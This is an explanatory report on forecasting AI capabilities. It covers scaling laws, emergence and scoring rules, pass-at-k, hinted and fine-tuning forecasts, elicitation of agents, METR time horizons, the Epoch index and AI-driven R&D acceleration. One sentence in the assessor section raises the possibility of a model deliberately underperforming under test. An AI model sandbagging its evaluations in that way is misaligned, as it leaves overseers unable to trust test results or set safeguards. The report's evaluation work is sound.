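Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between the two largest versions of GPT-3, and all-or-nothing scoring explains only part of that jump. If each answer had three equally hard digits, accuracy per digit would have been about 43% for the smaller model and 93% for the larger, which is a less abrupt but still large change.

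One reply to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo is that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters. A break-in that needs ten correct steps fails if the attacker gets only nine right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the choice of measure depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. A smooth measure can give an operator earlier warning, but the danger still rises steeply, so the forecast of accuracy per step has to be very precise. If an operator expects an accuracy of 0.95 and could be wrong by 0.03 either way, the chance of completing all ten steps could be anywhere from 43% to 82%.

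Other researchers reply that some jumps remain under smooth measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured the probability that partly trained models gave to the correct answer on two large exams, one in English and one in Chinese. This probability, like accuracy, began to rise only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. They propose calling an ability emergent if it appears only in models whose loss is below some threshold.

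*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the test that the 2023 paper used to search for jumps in a large collection of benchmarks. The test divides the total gain across model sizes by the median gain from one size to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gains are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the result is 85 / 10 = 8.5. That was too low to count as emergent, despite the 70-point gain in the last step.

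Chance may produce some of the jumps too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small models to add, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models' scores fell into two clusters under both exact scoring and a continuous measure, the highest loss on any one token of the answer. If large models behave the same way, an operator that can afford only one large run might get a model from either cluster.

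The scoring rule therefore explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that the 2023 paper accepted that some could be genuine. An operator that sees a score stuck near zero should measure partial progress before concluding that the model is far from gaining the ability, but a jump is still possible even if partial progress is flat.

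### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Multiple-choice tests have a problem that partial credit does not fix. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a model's probabilities turn into a score. The model assigns the correct answer a probability among all the text that could come next. The scoring program then keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice.

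Consider a question with one correct option and three wrong ones:

| | Correct option | Wrong options | Correct option's share | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller model | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 50% | Right |
| Larger model | 0.10 | 0.15, 0.03, 0.02 | 33% | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer five times as much probability as the smaller one does, but still gets the question wrong because it has also learned that one of the wrong options is plausible. A forecast of the score therefore has to predict the probabilities of the specific wrong options as well as that of the correct answer.

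To measure how much this matters, the team tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks and calculated, for each question, the correlation between training computation and the model's score. On a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. When the score also took the wrong options into account, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and scoring each answer as simply right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, a smooth measure that Schaeffer had used in 2023 to remove apparent jumps in performance, did not restore the high correlations.

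These correlations are for single questions, and much of the scatter cancels out when scores are averaged over a whole test. Krajewski's predictions for six multiple-choice benchmarks were off by 0.5 to 3 points. The problem is more serious when an operator cares about a few specific questions, such as those that test one step in making a weapon. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers might find scaling laws for the wrong answers too.

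### Equal loss, unequal ability

Another weakness of estimating ability from loss is that loss describes a model before post-training. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) with data from two companies. He compared pretraining losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the values reported in a Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

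| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so only losses from the same company are comparable. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, though their losses differ by only 0.002. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. GPT-4.5 predicted text clearly better than GPT-4o but scored only 10 points higher on the index, which left it well below o3.

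Among newer models, too, a model with a lower loss can have a lower score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has a loss of 0.243 and an index score of 177.4, while an unreleased model the company had in August 2026 has a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8.

An operator that had fitted a curve from loss to index scores on models like GPT-4o would have forecast about 127 for o3. The second step of a two-step fit, from loss to score, is therefore valid only for models with the same kind of post-training as those used for the fit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. Loss is therefore more useful for predicting that a model will be powerful than for ruling it out.

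Loss can be misleading for years at a time, even as a record of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A change in how OpenAI split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison somewhat. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training, including the shift to models that reason at length before they answer. In 2026, loss began to fall several times faster, but 机器之心 reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no matching acceleration in index scores.

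Some of the gain from post-training may be predictable. *Universal scaling law* (2026) cites work that found S-shaped curves linking the scale of reinforcement learning to benchmark accuracy, as others had found for pretraining. Such a curve could help an operator forecast the results of a longer run of a method it already uses, but it would not have helped anyone forecast o1 before OpenAI developed the method behind it. Zhang's upper curves have the same limitation, since they cover only recipes that people have already tried.

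According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki, who published the OpenAI losses, writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that further transformative abilities should come at 0.68 to 0.70. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

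The objection holds for the mathematics, because Pachocki matched the ability to the loss after the model had shown it. Researchers have made successful forecasts, such as OpenAI's for HumanEval, but these concerned tests that already existed and that smaller models could partly pass. Nobody had a curve that linked the loss of a model like GPT-4 to the solution of a famous open problem. Pachocki's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, and OpenAI's unreleased November model is already at 0.732. But "transformative abilities" is too vague to check, and an operator can't tell from it which safeguards to have ready by then.

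## Finding abilities before they show in ordinary tests

A model that scores zero on a test may be unable to do the task, or it may succeed too rarely for the test to detect. It may also fail for an unrelated reason, such as not knowing how to use the tools provided. In the last two cases, a persistent user or further training could bring out the ability, so an operator that relies on the score may have too few safeguards.

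### Rare successes and pass-at-k

Suppose a model solves a task once in 10,000 tries on average. An evaluator who runs it 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing nothing but failures, while someone who runs it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Both figures come from the formula for pass-at-k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

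Here p is the chance of success on one attempt. Evaluators don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the successes s, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, pass@10 is 9.8%. Putting p = 2/200 into the first formula gives 9.6%, but this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. A benchmark's pass@k is the mean of its problems' pass@k values.

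If a model fails every attempt, the evaluator can still calculate an upper limit on its success rate. A model with a success rate of 3/n would fail n times in a row only about 5% of the time, so n failures rule out rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. A hundred failures are therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures.

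How much pass@k matters in practice depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a server learns at once which attempt worked, but someone with 10,000 candidate recipes for a chemical has to test them to find one that works. A high pass@k is also weak evidence of ability when random guesses often succeed. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.

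When models fail most single attempts at a task, letting them try each problem many times gives forecasters a trend to fit. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using up to 10,000 attempts per problem. For single attempts at school mathematics, the fitted curve levelled off at a success rate of about 14%. With 100 or more attempts, it no longer levelled off, and scores rose more steeply with training computation. But the extra attempts did not let forecasters predict further ahead. Forecasts were reliable only if the largest model in the fit had at least a hundredth of the target model's training computation, or about a thirtieth when forecasting scores for 10,000 attempts.

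In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) used about 100 attempts per problem to group problems by how their success rates changed across small models. They discarded the groups with no usable trend, forecast the rest, and used existing models to convert that forecast into a score for the whole benchmark. Their average error for a 70-billion-parameter model was 1.36% over eight benchmarks. This method works for predicting an overall score, but the discarded problems include those that small models never solve, which an early warning would need to cover.

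### Training on the task

A second method is to fine-tune small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that this moves the jump in performance to weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They described the jump with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

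L is the model's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which scores begin to improve, B is the score before that point, and A is the slope after it. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E according to a second formula, E(D) = k(log D)^α + c. The team fitted both formulas to results from many small fine-tuned models, then extrapolated back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt to predict when a model will begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

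They fitted the formulas to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method accurately forecast jumps that needed 4.3 times as much computation on a broad knowledge exam and 3.9 times as much on school mathematics. The figures were only 2.3 on a grammar test and 1.9 on a test of everyday reasoning. An operator whose next model will use ten times the computation of its last could miss a jump that occurs between the two. The team counted a forecast as accurate if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, which is a wide margin for a large model. In the Hoffmann example, a hundredfold increase in computation lowered the loss by slightly more than that.

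Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 0.16%. They forecast that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no such model existed to test the forecast. They do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or makes the ability develop sooner. They warn that the method may help less with agent tasks, which combine many skills.

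### Giving partial hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the model unchanged and make the test easier. They have three ways of giving a hint:

- show the model the first part of a correct solution, reworded so that it does not contain the answer
- show the whole solution with some of its words hidden
- let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each token

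At every level of help, accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the model, even among models that scored near zero without help. A single formula covers both variables:

accuracy = max(F, G + (A − G) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of training computation, H is the amount of help, F is the score of models that cannot yet do the task, and G and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve σ. One unit of H has the same effect as β₂/β₁ units of C. The forecaster fits the formula to small models at many levels of help, then sets H to zero to forecast how a large model will score without help.

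The team tested this on school mathematics, using models trained on the same recipe with increasing amounts of computation. Without help, every model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2%. A model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9%, and the team forecast this to within 3 percentage points using the third kind of hint and models of at most 10²⁰ operations. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12. The team's forecast extrapolated a thousandfold from scores near zero, much further than fine-tuning or repeated sampling had achieved.

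The forecasts were sensitive to chance differences between training runs. The team had trained extra copies of the small models with different random seeds, and without those copies the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The other two kinds of hint gave large errors in opposite directions on this ladder, so averaging them worked better than using either alone. Four other model families gave encouraging results, but none was a true ladder trained on one recipe.

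The main obstacle for an operator is that hints require a verified solution, so nobody can show a model half of an attack that no one has devised. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried the method on safety tests or on agents, although they suggest that an agent could start partway through a successful run.

### Predicting an agent from its base model

NVIDIA researchers did something similar for base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training. These models usually fail at agent tasks because they cannot format their commands correctly. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, took successful runs by stronger models on software repair tasks and reran the tests after every change to the code. This identified the decisive step, the first one after which the tests passed. They then gave each base model everything before that step and measured three things:

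- the probability it gave to the successful action
- whether it could pick that action out from three that had failed
- whether any of up to 32 continuations of its own passed the tests

The researchers compared these results with the scores of ten models after post-training. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. On runs from a separate benchmark, the correlations were 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95. For HumanEval, the benchmark OpenAI used in its GPT-4 forecast, the correlation was −0.39, so a high score on it did not indicate that a model would do well as an agent.

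This method predicts how base models will rank but not what they will score. An operator can therefore use it to choose which model to develop, but not to tell whether any of them will pass a particular threshold. The method also requires a stronger model that has already done the task, which the developer of the most capable model may not have.

### Elicitation and the rising ceiling

Qin, Huang and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) that base models fail as agents partly because of the test's format. They rewrote the agent programs, which pass a model's commands to a computer and return the results, so that a base model only had to continue a text log. They started each log with a few steps from another model's run, after checking that these steps did not contain the fix, and gave one short hint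 if the model repeated itself or submitted nothing. With one of these programs, six base models solved between 7% and 38% of a standard set of software repairs, with a single try at each and no change to their parameters.

This is an example of elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. The table shows how much the result for three of the models depended on the agent program and the number of tries.

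| Base model | SWE-agent, one try | SWE-agent, eight tries | OpenHands, one try | OpenHands, eight tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 46.60% | 32.95% | 55.40% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.38% | 24.20% | 4.00% | 14.40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 59.40% | 37.52% | 60.80% |

An evaluator who gave Qwen3.5-9B one try with SWE-agent would have measured less than half of what it achieved with another program and eight tries. Neither program was best for every model, so an evaluator has to test several programs. However, the extra successes were not dependable. Qwen3-30B did not solve any problem on every one of its eight tries.

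People keep finding ways to do more with a released model, even when its parameters stay the same. They write better prompts and agent programs, connect the model to new tools, and use more test-time computation (computation used while the model works on a task), for example on longer reasoning or more attempts. If the parameters are public, they can also fine-tune the model. A test on the day of release covers only the methods that the evaluators had and could afford at the time.

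### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

The operator itself can raise the ceiling much further with reinforcement learning, so it needs a forecast of what a longer run would add. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a saturating curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of computation, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation at which R has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. For example, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and B = 1 reaches 40% at 4,000 GPU-hours, 50% at 12,000 and 56% at 36,000.

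The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours. The curve closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it up to 45,000. Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another. These are good forecasts, but they extend to only two to three times the compute used for fitting, compared with 10,000 times for the forecast of GPT-4's loss. The team also measured success on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, so an operator cannot assume that the curve holds for other tasks.

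The ceiling A depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers during training slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore treats the formula as "a reading device rather than a universal law". An operator whose run levels off at 0.52 has learned that its recipe will yield little further improvement, but a competitor may have a better one.

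Later work found that the ceiling is hard to estimate in advance. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models to solve chess puzzles and could not determine the ceiling unless a run was long enough to level off. For shorter runs they used a straight line, which assumes the same gain from every tenfold increase in computation. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both a straight line of this kind and a saturating curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation, the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that also included programming problems levelled off as the saturating curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests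 but less so for programming and planning.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extrapolated much further in two video games. They could not forecast the average game score, because points do not track learning evenly, so they compared every pair of trained agents on the same game levels and calculated Elo ratings, as in chess. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of computation, and the trend continued up to a hundred times beyond the fitted range. But an Elo rating measures only how often one agent outscores another, not what an agent can do. In one of the games, the best model size did not always grow with computation, and the researchers doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

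Pretraining loss also gives some guidance. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with lower loss did better after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99. A language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. The models within each experiment had the same kind of post-training, whereas GPT-4o and o3 had different kinds.

If reinforcement learning only made a model more consistent at what it could already do occasionally, operators could use the base model's pass@k, for a large k, as an upper limit on what training could achieve. In support of this idea, Cheng and colleagues found that training usually raised success on the first try but lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. In the chess experiments, training on hard puzzles sometimes led the model to correct moves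 that the earlier model had given a probability below 5%.

Cheng and colleagues point out that such gains do not require new strategies. Training can make a strategy common that was previously too rare to appear in a thousand samples. Whether the strategy is new or was only rare, a base model that fails 1,024 times may still succeed after training.

### What an assessor should demand

The claim "the model cannot do this" is too vague to check. An assessor should ask the operator to state the number of attempts, the tools, the computation per attempt and the amount of further training that the claim covers. These should match what would be available to a determined user, including fine-tuning if the parameters will be public.

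If every attempt fails, the operator should report the number of attempts and the highest success rate consistent with those failures, not just a score of zero. It should also show the assessor records of the failed attempts. If most of them ended in a malformed command or an early submission, the test measured how well the system handled the test format rather than whether it has the ability.

The assessor also needs evidence that the elicitation was good enough. One check is to have the same team use the same methods to elicit an ability the model is already known to have. If they fail, their failure to elicit a dangerous ability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. The operator should also fine-tune the model on similar tasks and test it with partial solutions. A model that fails even when given nine-tenths of the solution is probably further from the ability than one that needs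 only a tenth. Results for smaller models, given the same help, would show how quickly models are approaching the ability. All of this assumes that the model is not deliberately doing worse under test.

Even a well-supported claim should have an expiry date, and the operator should repeat the tests after further reinforcement learning or when better agent programs appear.

For some tasks, running enough attempts to rule out a low success rate costs too much. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. The 30,000 failures needed to rule out a success rate of one in 10,000 would cost $90 million to $150 million. A hundred failures would cost at most $500,000, but they would not rule out a success rate of 3%. At that rate, an attacker who could afford 100 attempts would have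 a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

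## Extrapolating the pace of progress

An operator that needs two years to build a safeguard has to know roughly what AI systems will be able to do in two years, including systems trained with recipes nobody has invented yet. A scaling law describes only one recipe, so it cannot predict this. Researchers instead score leading models on a common scale, plot the scores against release dates and extend the line. They don't need to know how future models will work, but they have to assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate.

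### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour if the programmer has to work out the rules from examples. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours.

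METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, this is two hours. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. They then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. With a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.8, a model would succeed on 75% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about 11 minutes or less. In METR's data, the horizon for 80% success was likewise four to six times shorter than the one for 50%.

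Finally, the team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the models' release dates. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The line implied that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The slope of this line is more reliable than any single horizon. If the tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon rises together and the doubling time hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals.

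A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people new to the project about two hours. The model's own working time may be different. The horizon also doesn't show that the model can replace an employee for two hours, since employees who know the project may work much faster. On a set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

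### From seven months to 3.6 months

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach 2^(20/7), or about seven hours, in November 2026, 20 months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models that month and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

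The two figures come from different task sets, so changes in the models don't explain the whole gap between them. The 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An earlier revision of the task set also changed the estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, which made the trend steeper. The table gives the doubling time for each task set and the horizon it would imply for November 2026 if growth started from one hour in March 2025.

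| Models included in the fit | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2019 | 196 days: 9 hours | 196 days: 9 hours |
| From 2023 | 165 days: 13 hours | 131 days: 25 hours |
| From 2024 | 109 days: 48 hours | 89 days: 116 hours |

These forecasts differ by a factor of 13, mostly because of the choice of starting year. The 95% interval in the 2025 paper corresponds to only 6 to 13 hours. It allows for chance in the selection of tasks and in the models' attempts, but not for the possibility that the trend has changed.

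Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the expanded set and estimated the times for the rest. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate its limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considered results above 16 hours unreliable on the expanded set, which its *Progress Report* (2026) describes as nearly saturated.

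Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI systems. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour, so some of the fast growth between them probably came from crossing this range. That cannot explain the growth since March 2025, which started from horizons already above 30 minutes.

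*METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on the January revision, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computation. By November, horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is also tenfold a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

All these results are for tasks that a program can score. METR's November update also included work that requires judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the newest ones "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations,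 compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish, so operators who have a doubling time for software work still lack one for tasks such as choosing a research direction.

For software, the difference between the two doubling times affects how soon safeguards have to be ready. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach a working month (167 hours) in about nine months at the faster rate and eighteen at the slower one. The 2025 paper projected that they would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

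### The capability index and its units

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities by combining many benchmarks. Its formula resembles the one for time horizons, but it estimates difficulty from the models' own results instead of human times:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A program finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all need scores on the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap. On a benchmark with α = 1, a score of 88% puts a model 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a score of 27% puts it 1 unit below, so the two models are 3 units apart. Epoch AI then rescales the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

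Epoch found that the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. It also found a similar but smaller acceleration in time horizons, starting in October 2024, and notes that both roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models. The index is less precise about individual models. GPT-5.2 scores 152.0 (interval 149.0 to 157.0) and Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4), and because these intervals overlap, the scores don't reliably show which model is better.

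Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that neither scale has meaningful intervals. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nothing guarantees that a rise from 130 to 140 on the index is the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. The S-curve in the formula sets the spacing, and other curves can fit the benchmark scores just as well. Designers also choose new benchmarks to separate current models. If each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, the index could rise steadily while real progress slowed. The fitting program can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape, which Lewis thinks doubtful. These design choices could also have produced the 2024 acceleration in both the index and the time horizons.

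How fast time horizons seem to be improving depends on the scale used. Measured in hours, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) was larger than all previous progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, it was a little over one doubling.

Lewis's argument is strongest against claims that progress has sped up by some factor. Suppose the best index score at the end of each year is 130, 140, 150 and 170. The pace seems to double in the last year, but if the 20 points from 150 to 170 represent no more real improvement than the 10 before them, progress did not speed up. The argument is much weaker against forecasts stated in a scale's own units. Anyone with METR's month-long tasks can check whether models complete half of them by a given date, without settling how much more capable the models have become. An operator can avoid most of the problem by linking each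 safeguard to specific tasks.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Models improve because developers use more computation and because they find methods that get more out of each operation. Researchers call the second kind of gain algorithmic progress, and measure it by asking how much more computation an older method would need to match a newer one. The answer is a "compute multiplier", and multiplying it by the computation actually used gives effective compute:

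effective compute = training computation × compute multiplier

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would be as effective as one of 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations using the methods of two years earlier.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although computation is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and Kaplan says that public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. Such errors lead outsiders to underestimate algorithmic progress. If they think a model used four times as much computation as it did, they will put its compute multiplier at a quarter of its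 true value. A regulator who only counted chips would also miss much of the improvement.

### The break in OpenAI's loss

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss began falling seven times faster in February 2026. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out part of the company's code. The lines met in February 2026, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

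Forecasts depend heavily on which line is used. OpenAI would get from the unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range for further transformative abilities, in about two and a half months at the newer slope and about a year and a half at the older one.

The measurement itself may be unreliable. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact. OpenAI changed its tokens with GPT-4o, about two years before the bend, so the change could have distorted the older slope but is unlikely to have caused the recent fall.

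Even a real bend may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described the model the company produced around March 2026. If this is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. A few months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether that will happen.

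Capability indexes did not bend in the same way. METR researchers have suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a benchmark question, so better single-token prediction need not improve long answers by the same amount. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its research reports.

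### Faster progress at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from a single company, and most of it is secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computation and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, which includes internal models, progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before.

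METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Outsiders can examine the index scores, but not METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

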